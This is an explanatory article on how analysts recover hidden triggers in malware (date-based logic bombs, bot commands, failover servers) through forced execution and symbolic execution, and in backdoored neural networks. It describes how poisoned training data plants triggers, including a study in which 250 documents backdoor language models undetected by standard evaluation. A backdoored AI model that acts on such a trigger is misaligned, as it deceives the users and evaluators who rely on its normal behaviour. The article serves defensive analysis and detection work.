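# Recovering Hidden Triggers in Malware and Neural Networks: Symbolic Execution, Forced Execution and Trigger Inversion

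## What a hidden trigger is and what recovering it means

A hidden trigger is a condition that makes a computer program or neural network do something its user never asked for. Until the condition holds, the program or network works normally, and ordinary testing finds nothing odd. Malicious software (malware) has long used such triggers. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, by Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, mentions the Michelangelo virus, which did its damage only on 6 March, and the Blaster worm, which didn't launch its attack until mid-August. Malicious code that runs only under a narrow condition is called a logic bomb. An attacker can also plant a trigger in a neural network by tampering with its training data, so that the network misbehaves whenever a particular sticker, phrase or pixel appears in the input. Such a network is called backdoored (or trojaned).

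Anyone vetting such a program or network has limited time, because the damage is under way once the trigger occurs. That may happen once a year, or only when the attacker chooses to send the trigger. Recovery methods try to identify the trigger, or at least the behaviour it activates, before then.

### A worm that attacks for one minute a year

In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues use a small worm to explain the problem. They modelled it on MyDoom, an email worm that launched denial-of-service attacks, flooding websites with traffic, on set dates. Their worm asks Windows for the local time and gets back a record with separate fields for the month, day, hour and minute. Four nested checks then test whether the day is 9, the hour is 10, the month is 11 and the minute is 6. If all four match, the worm launches a denial-of-service attack.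 Otherwise, it skips the attack and exits. The attack can therefore start only at 10:06 on 9 November, but in any year, because the code doesn't check the year.

The example supplies three terms that apply to everything that follows:

- The **trigger condition** is the condition that inputs or surroundings must meet for the hidden behaviour to start. Here it is day = 9 and hour = 10 and month = 11 and minute = 6.
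- A **trigger value** is one concrete input that meets the trigger condition, such as a clock reading of 10:06:30 on 9 November 2026.
- The **payload** is the hidden behaviour itself, in this case the flood of traffic.

A trigger condition is more useful to a defender than a single trigger value. NetSky.C, a worm that Brumley and colleagues analysed, attacked at any moment between six and nine in the morning on 26 February 2004. An analyst who recovered the condition would know the whole three-hour window, rather than one moment within it.

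Triggers can also depend on things other than the clock. Some keyloggers record keystrokes only when the title of the current window contains a certain word, and many bots (malware under remote control) sit idle until a command arrives over the network. Other malware looks for a particular file on the disk.

### Why guessing fails

The obvious way to find a trigger is trial and error, which here means setting the clock to a random time, running the worm, watching what it does, and repeating. For the four checks above, there are 31 × 24 × 12 × 60 = 535,680 combinations of day, hour, month and minute (including a few impossible dates, such as 31 June), and exactly one works. In their experiments, Moser and colleagues allowed up to 20 seconds for each path through a program. At that pace, trying every combination would take 124 days, even though this worm's check is very simple.

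Clock fields also have unusually few possible values. A 32-bit field, the size of an ordinary integer in many programs, can hold 4,294,967,296 values, and trying them all at 20 seconds each would take about 2,700 years.

Guessing fails when the trigger condition is narrow compared with the range of possible inputs, and the author of a logic bomb has good reason to make it narrow. If the condition is broad, guessing can work even when the input is large. For example, if the worm attacked on any date after 1 February, a random date would usually set it off, however many bits the date took up.

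The worm makes four separate comparisons, so an analyst can learn more from it than whether the whole trigger matched. A tester who could see which comparison failed could find the day first, then the hour, then the month, then the minute, in at most 31 + 24 + 12 + 60 = 127 tries. A tester who could also see the numbers that the date and time are compared with would not need to guess, because 9, 10, 11 and 6 are in the program's instructions. Methods for recovering malware triggers use this kind of information. Some combine the comparisons along one route through the program into a single formula, the path predicate, and pass it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula.

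### Reading the code and running it

If the trigger's numbers are in the instructions, an analyst could try to read them there without running the program. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) divides the field into static analysis, which inspects a program without executing it, and dynamic analysis, which executes the program and records what it does. Static analysis can potentially cover every route through the code, including those that run for only one minute a year, so in principle it is well suited to finding hidden triggers.

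Recovering a trigger from malware is much harder in practice. The analyst rarely has the source code and must work from the machine instructions. Malware writers often pack the program, compressing or encrypting it so that the real instructions appear in memory only once it runs. The NetSky and MyDoom samples that Brumley and colleagues studied were both packed. Static analysis also needs some information, such as the current date, that does not exist until run time. The volume of samples adds to the difficulty. Egele and colleagues cite averages from before 2010 of 4,300 new samples a day at Symantec and 12,300 at McAfee, two anti-virus companies.

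So analysts turned to automated dynamic analysis. They run the sample in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't harm outside systems. The sandbox is often an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor and memory. Some emulators also imitate the disk and network card, so that a whole operating system can run inside them. The analysis tool logs the sample's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data, and turns the log into a report.

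A sandbox report covers only one path through a program. If an analyst runs a worm set to trigger in November in a sandbox on 3 April, the log will show a call that reads the clock, followed by an exit, and the analyst could reasonably file the worm as harmless. To measure how much such runs miss, Moser and colleagues took 308 samples that an anti-virus company had collected in the wild, without selecting among them, and compared a simple run with a system that also explored the branches the simple run had not taken. Exploring these branches increased code coverage by more than 10 per cent in 151 samples, and they concluded that almost half the samples held significant hidden functionality. Ten per cent is a fairly low threshold for "significant", and code coverage is only an indirect measure of malicious behaviour, but in 43 samples the increase was above 200 per cent. The samples date from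 2006, so the exact share should not be applied to current malware.

Most of these methods run the malware, but they don't have to wait for the trigger condition to occur, such as the clock reaching 10:06 on 9 November. MineSweeper, the tool that Brumley and colleagues built, executes the sample in an emulator, QEMU, and intercepts each instruction. When the sample reads the time, MineSweeper replaces the result with unknowns, like x and y in algebra, and follows what the program does with them. Moser and colleagues use the same emulator with a copy of Windows 2000 inside. Their system lets the sample read the real date and take whichever branch that date leads to, then rewinds to the branching point and changes the value so that the other branch runs.

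Running the code may execute the payload, so the sandbox has to contain it. The system of Moser and colleagues intercepts every attempt to open a connection or send data, and reports success to the sample without passing anything on. Running the code also lets the malware inspect its environment. Some samples check for signs of an emulator or virtual machine and withhold their malicious behavior if they find any.

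### How a backdoor gets into a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier the input is the brightness of each pixel, and the output is a probability for each class, say each of the ten digits. In between lie several layers, and each layer does the same kind of arithmetic:

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the list of numbers output by the previous layer, w_i and b_i are layer i's weights and biases, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Two networks of the same shape can run on identical code even if one recognizes digits and the other classifies clothes, because they differ only in their weights and biases. Training sets these values by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs are close to the labels on a large collection of examples.

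Anyone who controls some of the training examples can therefore influence the network's weights. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the bottom right corner of every image is dark. They added altered copies of some images, each with one bright pixel in that corner and a wrong label, and trained an ordinary digit classifier on the mixture. Training fitted the network to the labels as usual, so it also learned to treat a bright corner pixel as the sign of a different digit.

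They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and in some cases it was lower. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 per cent of the time. Customers test networks on clean images, so they would have no reason to reject this one.

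The terms used for the worm also apply to neural networks. The trigger condition is that the corner pixel is bright and, in these 90 networks, that the image shows the chosen digit. Any image that meets the condition is a trigger value, and the misclassification is the payload. A backdoored network also has a target, which is the class or text it produces when triggered.

The worm and the network differ in where the condition is stored. It takes up four comparison instructions in the worm, but no line of code holds it in the network. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to use training to build the detector into the existing weights. The detector sometimes leaves visible traces. In the digit network, they found first-layer filters that seemed to do nothing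 except recognise the backdoor. In a street-sign network, which they had trained to read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit, they found no such filters, only groups of neurons in a late layer that became active when the sticker was present. They found those neurons by comparing images with and without the sticker, which an inspector who does not know the trigger cannot do.

The condition can also depend on more than whether a pattern is present. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on detecting backdoored networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes test networks in which a coloured polygon caused an error only on images of one class, only in one part of the image, or only in one colour. Finding the polygon's shape would recover only part of the trigger condition.

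Language models can be backdoored in the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights and biases) on text that included a few documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and coherent text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Gibberish is a crude payload, chosen because it is easy to measure during training, and continued training on clean text somewhat weakened a related backdoor. Still, a standard evaluation that never includes the trigger phrase can miss the backdoor entirely.

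### Three separate questions

Someone examining a suspect program or network may want to know whether it contains hidden behaviour, what that behaviour does, and what sets it off. A method may answer only one of these questions, though people tend to talk as if "finding the trigger" answered all three.

Suppose a sandbox happens to run the November worm at 10:06 on 9 November. The analyst will have a full description of the payload and a value that triggers it, the clock reading. But the analyst will not know that the clock mattered, because a worm that attacks every time it starts could have produced the same report.

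An analyst can also know the exact trigger condition without having a value that meets it. Brumley and colleagues discuss a program that, before attacking, puts an input through SHA-1, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and compares the result with a stored number. They suggest continuing into the guarded code anyway, which would expose the payload but would not establish that any real input reaches that code.

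The gaps are different for neural networks. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters without running the network. It can flag a network as probably backdoored, but it doesn't recover the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave, which gives a candidate trigger. It is less certain that anyone planted the behaviour, because clean networks are also fooled by some inputs, known as adversarial examples, and these look very much like triggers from the outside. False alarms from ordinary misclassification were a problem throughout the IARPA programme.

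Even in theory, no method can determine for every program whether it contains hidden behaviour. As Brumley and colleagues note, the trigger condition could be that some arbitrary computation ends, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will end. A search that finds nothing rules out hidden behaviour only on the paths it covered, and coverage is often partial. When Moser and colleagues stopped each analysis after 100 seconds, 42 per cent of their samples still had unexplored paths.

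## Exploring both sides of a branch by rewinding the program

An analyst could restart the program with a different input to see the side of a branch that a sandbox run did not take, but would first have to know which input to change and what to change it to. Moser and colleagues' rewinding system works this out as the program runs by tracking each input to the branch where the program tests it.

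The system follows the information using taint tracking, which labels input data and tracks where the labels go. The labels start at system calls, the requests through which a program gets anything from the operating system. Moser and colleagues picked calls that malware tends to act on, including those that read the clock, a file or the network and those that check whether a file, a Windows registry entry or an internet connection exists. If a call returns a block of data, each byte gets its own label. The emulator keeps a second, "shadow" memory that records the label for each byte of real memory, and when an instruction copies a labelled byte, the label goes with it.

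Whenever the program branches on a labelled value, the system takes a snapshot, which copies the process's memory and processor registers, the labels, and everything the system has recorded about them. The program then continues down the side that its actual input selects. When it tries to exit, the system intercepts the request and restores the most recent snapshot that still has an unexplored side. The system does the same if the program crashes or spends 20 seconds on one path. The time limit is there because a worm's spreading routine often loops forever.

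### One small program, run three ways

Moser and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a program that prints "ok" for exactly one input:

```
x = read_input()
if x > 0:
    if x < 2:
        print "ok"
exit
```

Suppose the input is 2. The program reaches the first check, and since x carries a label, the system takes a snapshot. The check succeeds, so the system records that x > 0 on this path. At the second check, the system takes another snapshot. This check fails, so the system records x ≥ 2, and the program tries to exit. A normal sandbox report would end here and show no printed output.

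The system restores the second snapshot. The second check succeeds only if x < 2, and the condition x > 0 still applies because the program already passed the first check. The constraint solver returns 1, the only whole number that fits. The system writes 1 into x, and the program prints "ok". When the program next tries to exit, the system restores the first snapshot, where nothing limits x yet, and picks a value that fails the first check, such as 0. The program tries to exit again, and the system allows it because no unexplored sides remain.

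Besides helping to choose the next value, the recorded conditions at any point in a run describe every labelled input that leads there by the same path. For a worm that switches itself off after a certain date, they would give the whole range of dates on which it is active. The method can therefore recover a trigger condition and not only a trigger value, but the condition covers just one path. If two paths lead to the same payload, each has its own condition, and the full trigger condition is met when either one holds.

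### Changing an input everywhere it has been

Changing x alone can leave copies of the same input with the old value. In another example, a program reads the number 0 and passes a copy to a checking routine that exits unless the copy equals 5,384. If the system changed only the copy, the program would pass the check and then print the original number, 0. No real input could produce that run. A path that no real input can make the program follow is called infeasible, and a report based on one may describe behaviour that the malware can never show. The system therefore keeps an index of every memory location that holds each label, and rewrites all the locations for a label together.

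Copies of a value are easy to update because they all take the same new value. But programs often calculate a result from their input and test that result. The system then gives the result a new label and records how it relates to the input. For example, if the program adds 10 to a value labelled l₀, the system labels the result l₁ and stores the constraint l₁ = l₀ + 10. Before rewriting a value, the system collects every constraint connected to it, directly or through other labels, and solves them together to get a new value for each label.

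Converting text to a number, which programs do constantly, shows how far this goes. Suppose the input is the text "00" and the program tests whether the number it represents is 82. Computers store the digits 0 to 9 as the character codes 48 to 57, so the conversion produces these constraints, where c₁ and c₂ are the two characters:

d₁ = c₁ − 48

d₂ = c₂ − 48

n = 10d₁ + d₂

To take the other branch, the system needs n = 82. The recorded conditions include the conversion routine's checks that each character is a digit, so the only solution is d₁ = 8 and d₂ = 2. Without those checks, the equation would have many other solutions, such as d₁ = 7 and d₂ = 12. The system changes the text to "82" and updates every intermediate result to match.

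All of these relationships are linear, meaning each value is a sum of other values multiplied by constants. The solver that Moser and colleagues used handles only linear relationships. If a program combines the bits of an input with operations like XOR, or uses the input to look up an entry in a table, the system marks the labels involved and doesn't explore the other side of any branch that depends on them. *Analyzing Malicious Code and Infrastructure*, Moser's 2009 doctoral thesis, presents the system with the same restriction. A more powerful solver would remove part of this restriction, though not for one-way functions.

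The system can thus leave one side of a branch unexplored for two reasons. If the linear constraints have no solution, no values of the labelled inputs could have taken the program down that side after the path it had followed so far. If the constraints are not linear, that side may still be reachable and may hold the payload.

Even a consistent rewrite can create a situation that would not occur on a real computer, because the solver accounts only for conditions the program has checked. Moser and colleagues often saw programs check that a pointer (a memory address) was not zero. To explore the non-zero branch, the system set the pointer to an arbitrary non-zero address, and the program usually crashed when it tried to use that address.

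### What a snapshot can't rewind

Moser and colleagues saved only the state of the process because they judged it too slow for the emulator to save the whole virtual machine at every branch. On average, each snapshot took 4 milliseconds and used about 3.5 megabytes. Samples needed 32 snapshots on average, although one needed 1,210.

A snapshot of the process alone doesn't include the operating system's state, so rewinding the process leaves that state unchanged. If the program closes a file after the snapshot and is then rewound, its memory still lists the file as open, although Windows has closed it. Moser and colleagues avoided this problem by intercepting each request to close a file or release memory and returning immediately without carrying it out, so that everything the program had at the time of the snapshot is still there.

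A remote server is harder to handle because it would receive the same message again after each rewind and would probably drop the connection. This is one reason the system only simulates connecting and sending. When the sample tries to read from the network, the system gives it a string of random characters, each of them labelled. If the sample then compares those characters with a command, the system can use the constraints to work out the expected command. However, the sample never receives anything that only the real server could supply, such as a second program to download and run.

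### What the extra paths contained

The 308 samples in the evaluation came from 92 malware families, mostly worms that spread by email or by exploiting software flaws. They included 18 of the 20 entries on the July 2006 list of common viruses from Kaspersky, an anti-virus company. Of the 308, 229 read at least one of the tracked sources. The clock and the network were the most common sources, each read by 134 samples. Only 172 samples used the data they read to decide a branch. Many of the others read their own program file to copy themselves elsewhere and never tested its contents.

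Moser and colleagues compared the number of basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no branch inside them, reached by exploration with the number reached by a plain run. Exploration reached over 10 per cent more blocks in 151 of the 172 samples that had another side to explore. The largest increase was 3,413.58 per cent, for a worm called Plexus.B, which runs its payload only if its own file name contains "upu.exe". The file had a different name when it entered the sandbox, so the plain run covered very little, which is part of why the percentage is so large.

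Extra coverage may not include anything malicious. In this experiment, 116 samples checked for a mutex, a named marker that a program can create in Windows to show that a copy of it is already running. On a clean machine the marker is absent and the malware runs normally. The system also explores the other branch, as if the marker existed, and the program exits. This tells the analyst only that a certain mutex stops the malware. In the 21 samples where coverage rose by less than 10 per cent, most of the new code was on similarly uninformative paths, where an error soon ended the program. A small gain can still matter, because a routine that wipes a disk may be only a few blocks long.

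Measuring coverage as a share of the whole program would not solve the problem. Botacin's *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, a survey with experiments on 21,000 malware samples, includes the objection that malware often contains large amounts of code that never runs. Some of it is there to confuse analysts, and some is left over from a legitimate program that the attacker modified. A tool could explore everything that matters in such a sample and still get a low coverage score.

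Individual cases are better evidence that the method finds triggers. Blaster gets the day and month from Windows as text, converts them to numbers and launches its attack if the day is above 15 and the month is 8 or later. An ordinary run on 1 January shows no attack. The system rewinds to the day check and changes the day, then does the same at the month check, and reaches the attack with both conditions recorded. Moser and colleagues summarise the result as an attack after 15 August, but the condition in the code they print is narrower, since Blaster would attack on 16 September but not on 1 September. An analyst would learn this from the recorded conditions, but not from a single date that triggers the attack.

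The Kriz virus looks for a file called KRIZED.TT6 in the Windows system folder. If the file is missing, Kriz copies itself into the folder and stops, so an ordinary run shows only the installation. The malicious behaviour appears once the analysis system makes Kriz proceed as if the file exists.

The bot rxBot waits for commands in a chat channel and compares each line it receives with words such as "getcdkeys" and "driveinfo". The system recovered command words and the action each one triggers. Bots of this kind could accept more than 100 commands, so recovering them by hand is slow. A program usually compares two strings one character at a time, and each character would count as a separate branch. To avoid this, the system recognises the pattern and explores only two cases, one where the strings differ at the first character and one where they match completely.

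### When time runs out

The limit of 100 seconds per sample allowed only five paths to run for their full 20 seconds. Although 58 per cent of the samples still finished, this figure overstates how well the system explored multiple paths, because 136 of the 308 samples never branched on a labelled value and so had only one path to run. If the percentage refers to all 308, about 129 samples ran out of time, which is three-quarters of the 172 that did branch on a labelled value. The system may also have missed paths in the samples that finished, because it counts a branch as dealt with when the solver can't handle the constraints.

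The system always returns to the most recent snapshot, so it reaches the other sides of the earliest branches last. If a sample's first run goes through a long series of checks, time may run out before the system gets back to the first of them.

A longer limit would help some samples, but each new branch can double the number of paths, and malware writers can add branches on purpose. Later researchers tried to explore fewer paths by deciding in advance what they were looking for. Nobody has settled how best to do this for malware in general, and Botacin found no systematic comparison of the ways to prune paths.

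### Blocking one server at a time

Botnets, networks of infected computers under remote control, depend on command servers, and their operators often give each bot a list of backups. The bot contacts a backup only if the main server is unreachable, so the backups stay hidden while the main server works. Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and Platzer, in *Detecting Malware’s Failover C&C Strategies with SQUEEZE*, used rewinding to find them. They already knew the trigger condition, a failed connection, so they didn't need labels or a constraint solver. Their tool, SQUEEZE, takes a snapshot each time the malware tries to contact a new address, and the only choice to explore is whether the connection succeeds.

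SQUEEZE lets real traffic through and blocks selectively, because cutting off the network entirely doesn't work. Some samples are only downloaders and have to fetch the bot first, and more than a tenth of the samples checked their connection by contacting a popular site such as Google. One of SQUEEZE's two strategies allows everything until the malware contacts a known command server, then blocks that server and, by default, whatever the bot tries next. The other lets each connection go ahead and compares the traffic with 192 known patterns of command traffic. If there is a match, SQUEEZE rewinds to a snapshot taken just before the connection and blocks it, so the bot doesn't have to resume a half-finished exchange with that server.

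In March 2011, Neugschwandtner and colleagues ran 8,346 samples, about half with each strategy. Blocking by known address revealed 201 command servers that plain sandbox runs had missed, an increase of 12.6 per cent, and blocking by traffic pattern revealed 185, an increase of 19.7 per cent. The percentages don't show which strategy is better, because each strategy ran on different samples. Blocking may not account for the whole gain, because they compared SQUEEZE with an earlier plain run of each sample, and Botacin found that malware often behaves differently from one run to the next even without interference. They may also have missed some backup servers, because they counted only servers whose traffic matched a known pattern, which excludes any that were offline or used a different format.

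Some of the discoveries clearly depended on the blocking. Palevo samples tried one fixed address, then another, and then generated domain names, 42 of them in one case. Pakes samples waited several minutes between servers, and SQUEEZE had to move the clock forward by more than half an hour to reveal 20 more addresses in one of them. More than 40 per cent of all samples stopped communicating after a block. Zbot samples did so because they had no backup servers to try, as the family's leaked source code confirmed.

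### Rewinding to unpack code

*RAMBO*, by Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, narrowed the search differently. It deals with packers that decrypt each piece of a program just before it runs and encrypt it again afterwards. Running such a program once exposes only the code on one path. To recover the rest, an analyst has to make the program enter every piece at least once, but doesn't need to follow every path or know which input leads where.

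RAMBO begins with a plain run and examines the code that the run decrypted, looking for jumps into regions that are still encrypted. It then explores the branches that lead to those jumps, and repeats the process with whatever new code appears. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues tried this on three bots, which they had packed themselves, and compared it with eight hours of exploration without the guidance:

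| Bot | Plain run | Guided | Unguided, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiten | 5 of 31 functions | 27 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| SDBot | 2 of 7 memory pages | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| SpyBot | 3 of 9 memory pages | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Guidance made a large difference for all three programs, and the functions recovered from Kaiten included all 22 of the bot's main commands. But results from three hand-picked programs can't show how often the method would work on malware in general.

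RAMBO also gives up some of the consistency that Moser and colleagues worked to preserve. If the solver can't satisfy all the conditions on a path, RAMBO drops the earlier ones and solves only for the latest branch. As a last resort, it forces a branch that no labelled input controls. In the final round, RAMBO dropped earlier conditions at 19 of 544 branches for Kaiten and at 122 of 153 for SpyBot. The analyst ends up with all of SpyBot's code, but has no command known to reach much of it.

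## Solving branch conditions with symbolic execution

The rewinding system of Moser and colleagues first runs the program on a real input, then changes that input at one branch after another. Symbolic execution runs the program on variables instead of a real input. It collects the conditions that each path puts on those variables, and only then uses a constraint solver to find actual values that satisfy them.

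### The worm's path predicate, branch by branch

The worm that attacks at 10:06 on 9 November gets the time from Windows in a 16-byte record. Brumley and colleagues' tool, MineSweeper, replaces each byte of that record with a new variable. D, H, M and N denote the day, hour, month and minute fields.

The worm's first check compares D with 9 and jumps to the exit if they differ. D has no value yet, so the jump could go either way, and MineSweeper writes a formula for each direction: D = 9 for carrying on and D ≠ 9 for leaving. The second check splits the path that carried on. Both new formulas keep D = 9, and one adds H = 10 while the other adds H ≠ 10. After four checks there are five paths, each with its own path predicate (∧ means "and"):

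| Path predicate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| D ≠ 9 | exit |
| D = 9 ∧ H ≠ 10 | exit |
| D = 9 ∧ H = 10 ∧ M ≠ 11 | exit |
| D = 9 ∧ H = 10 ∧ M = 11 ∧ N ≠ 6 | exit |
| D = 9 ∧ H = 10 ∧ M = 11 ∧ N = 6 | attack |

The last row is the trigger condition. Between them, the five formulas cover every possible clock reading.

Most programs do calculations on an input before testing the result, so a path predicate has to include those calculations. MineSweeper first translates each machine instruction into simpler ones that make its side effects explicit, because a single instruction on an Intel processor can change several status flags that a later jump may test. It then gives every intermediate result its own name. The day check becomes t₁ = D and t₂ = (9 ≠ t₁), followed by the condition t₂ = 0, which holds when D is 9. If the worm had added 3 to the day before testing it, the formula would have one more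 line, and the solver would take that line into account when solving for D.

MineSweeper's solver, STP, can handle non-linear formulas and operations on individual bits, so it can attempt many of the branches that Moser and colleagues' linear solver had to leave unexplored. However, Brumley and colleagues found that division and remainder operations slowed STP down a lot.

### What the solver's answer tells the analyst

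If the solver finds that the formula is satisfiable, it returns values that satisfy it, such as D = 9, H = 10, M = 11 and N = 6. The analyst then has both the trigger condition and a trigger value, and can easily check the value by running the worm on it.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the path is infeasible. Suppose the worm had a second payload behind the same four checks and a fifth check that the day is later than the 20th. Its path predicate would contain both D = 9 and D > 20, which no date can satisfy. The analyst can rule out that path, whereas any number of failed test runs would leave some doubt. But the proof covers only one path, and another path might lead to the same payload.

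The proof also holds only if the formula describes the program correctly. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a check that i is positive and 254,748,364 × i is negative. A tool that reasons with ordinary arithmetic would wrongly declare the path infeasible, because the product of two positive numbers is always positive. In a real program, a 32-bit integer that grows past 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number, so i = 9 passes the check.

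In theory, STP could solve every formula that MineSweeper produces, because each path is finite and each variable has a finite number of possible values, but in practice it sometimes runs out of time or memory. The analyst then doesn't know whether the path is feasible, and MineSweeper moves on to other paths, possibly missing the payload. The unsolved formula is still somewhat useful because it contains the conditions an input would have to meet to follow the path.

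### How MineSweeper runs a sample

The analyst first chooses trigger types, the inputs that MineSweeper should treat as variables. These can be the clock, the keyboard, the network or the result of any system or library call. If the analyst leaves out an input that matters, it keeps its real value, and MineSweeper explores only one side of the branches that depend on it. To reduce that risk, MineSweeper can monitor which inputs the program reads and prompt the analyst about each one. For a type that isn't on MineSweeper's standard list, the analyst must also specify where in memory the result will appear.

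MineSweeper then runs the program with mixed execution. Before each instruction, it checks whether any value the instruction uses came from a trigger input. If none did, the instruction runs on ordinary numbers and adds nothing to the formula. But if the program uses the day to decide where to store something, MineSweeper can't determine which memory cell has changed. In the worst case, it has to treat everything the program later reads from memory as symbolic. Brumley and colleagues rarely saw this happen in their tests.

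MineSweeper's path selector picks untried branches first and puts further iterations of a loop at the end of the queue, so a long loop doesn't hold up the rest of the search. MineSweeper restarts the program for each path instead of saving snapshots, because Brumley and colleagues judged that saving and restoring all the state would be too complex.

When the solver finds a trigger value, a component called the runner executes the original program in a controlled environment, intercepts its request for the time and supplies that value. If the program reads the clock twice, the runner can supply a different time for each reading, because each has its own variables. The two times could be inconsistent with a real clock. For example, the second could be earlier than the first if the program never compares them.

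### Four programs with known triggers

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on two email worms, a commercial keylogger and Tribe Flood Network (TFN), a tool that floods targets with traffic on command:

| Program | Total time | Solver time | Branches on trigger inputs | Symbolic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | 28 min | 2.2 min | 11 | 0.00136% |
| NetSky | 9 min | 0.3 min | 6 | 0.00040% |
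| Perfect Keylogger | 2 min | under 0.1 min | 2 | 0.00508% |
| TFN | 21 min | 6.5 min | 14 | 0.00052% |

Even in the keylogger, only about one instruction in 20,000 depended on a trigger input. Mixed execution is practical because the formulas leave out nearly all the instructions the program executes.

NetSky checks for day 26, month 2 and year 2004, then compares the hour with 6, 7 and 8 in turn. Three paths lead to the attack, and the analyst must join their predicates with "or" to get the three-hour window. MineSweeper found two attack dates in MyDoom, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date the worm stops spreading, 12 February. It also recovered the command values that the analyzed version of TFN accepts, which vary between versions.

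Perfect Keylogger searches the window title for a chosen word with strstr, a standard library function. As with rxBot's command words, every character compared added another branch, so MineSweeper made very slow progress. Brumley and colleagues then wrote a summary function, a short description of what strstr returns, and MineSweeper used it in place of strstr's code. The two minutes reported for Perfect Keylogger exclude the time spent writing the summary. Other programs that call strstr can reuse the summary, but a program with its own text-matching routine would need a new one.

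Analysts already knew what triggered the worms and the keylogger, and Brumley and colleagues confirmed that MineSweeper had found all the known triggers. The results on these four well-understood programs are good evidence that the method works on real malware, but they don't measure how often it would miss an undocumented trigger.

### How paths multiply

The worm has only five paths because each failed check leads straight to the exit. If a program makes every check regardless of how the earlier ones turned out, each check can double the number of paths. This growth is called path explosion. A program with n independent branches has up to 2ⁿ paths, which is 32 for five branches and more than a trillion for 40.

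Lim and Reps (2010) show in *BCE* how little of that work may be useful. Their tool, the Botnet-Command Extractor, looks for the commands that a bot obeys. In one example, a program makes five independent text comparisons, two of which each control a call to a Windows function. If each comparison counts as one branch, 24 of the program's 32 paths reach at least one of those calls, but the analyst only needs to learn two command words.

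To reduce the search, BCE first works out which branches can affect whether the bot calls Windows, and explores only those. Once a path has reached such a call, BCE stops exploring later branches unrelated to that call. A program with n independent commands then needs n paths instead of 2ⁿ, although the analyst has to try combinations of commands by hand.

On four bots, Lim and Reps counted the distinct paths that ended in a Windows call and the rounds of execution that BCE needed to find them:

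| Bot | With both reductions | With neither (search unfinished) |
|---|---|---|
| dBot | 18 paths in 89 rounds | 11 in 142 |
| AgoBot | 17 in 123 | 13 in 167 |
| SpyBot | 31 in 279 | 25 in 528 |
| EvilBot | 17 in 133 | 11 in 308 |

With both reductions, the searches finished in 21 to 91 minutes, so BCE could report that nothing was left to find within the reduced search. With only one reduction or neither, BCE never finished. BCE also reports the conditions on a command's arguments. For example, if a bot passes a number to Windows only when it is above 0 and below 25, BCE gives the analyst that range and some sample values.

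Lim and Reps tackled an easier problem than MineSweeper does. The bots had to be unpacked first, and a person had to point BCE to the part of the program that processes commands. BCE recovered AgoBot's "bot.quit" and "bot.die" but didn't recognise them as commands, because it looked only for Windows calls and these two only change values inside the bot.

### Loops, and why no tool can be complete

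A loop can create many paths in a very small program. One test program by Xu and colleagues repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The hidden code runs only if the loop counter ends at 25. Each round branches on whether the number is even, so 25 rounds allow up to 33,554,432 sequences of branches, though many of them are infeasible. But the starting number depends on a single typed character, so an analyst could quickly try every character. Symbolic execution helps with programs that have many possible inputs and few paths, unlike this one.

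Loops also cause the theoretical limit that Brumley and colleagues point out. If someone adds an attack after the last step of a harmless program, the attack can run only if that program finishes. A tool that always identified hidden attacks correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The proof shows that no tool can be right about every program, but a particular trigger may still be easy to find. Finding MyDoom's trigger dates took less than half an hour. Brumley and colleagues add that the realistic alternative is for a person to read the machine code, and that a formula that is difficult for the solver would probably be even harder for that person.

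### Modelling the rest of the computer

Programs call the operating system, so a symbolic execution tool must model what those calls return. MineSweeper needs a hand-written summary for any system call whose arguments depend on a trigger input. BCE skips Windows functions and uses random numbers as their results during ordinary execution and variables during symbolic execution.

A tool can also lose track of an input that leaves the program. Xu and colleagues wrote a test program that sends a number to the system's echo command, which prints whatever it receives, and reads the same number back. A tool that follows data only through the program's memory will treat the returned number as a constant and won't explore the branch that depends on it.

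In *Malware MultiVerse*, Botacin and Grégio (2021) try to avoid most of this modelling. They assume that the results of function calls decide every branch. Their tool, MalVerse, replaces each function with a stand-in that returns a variable, then solves for the results that lead towards suspicious behaviour. A statistical classifier trained on traces of benign and malicious programs picks out the suspicious paths. MalVerse then generates new functions that return the required results and loads them into the real sample in an ordinary sandbox. The sandbox can handle behaviour that symbolic execution tools often can't, such as several processes exchanging messages.

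In one example, the sample requests tracing by a debugger twice and checks that the first request succeeds and the second fails. MalVerse's replacement function counts the calls and returns the expected result for each. In another, the sample sleeps and then checks the clock to make sure that time has passed. MalVerse replaces both functions, so the sleep ends immediately but the clock appears to have advanced.

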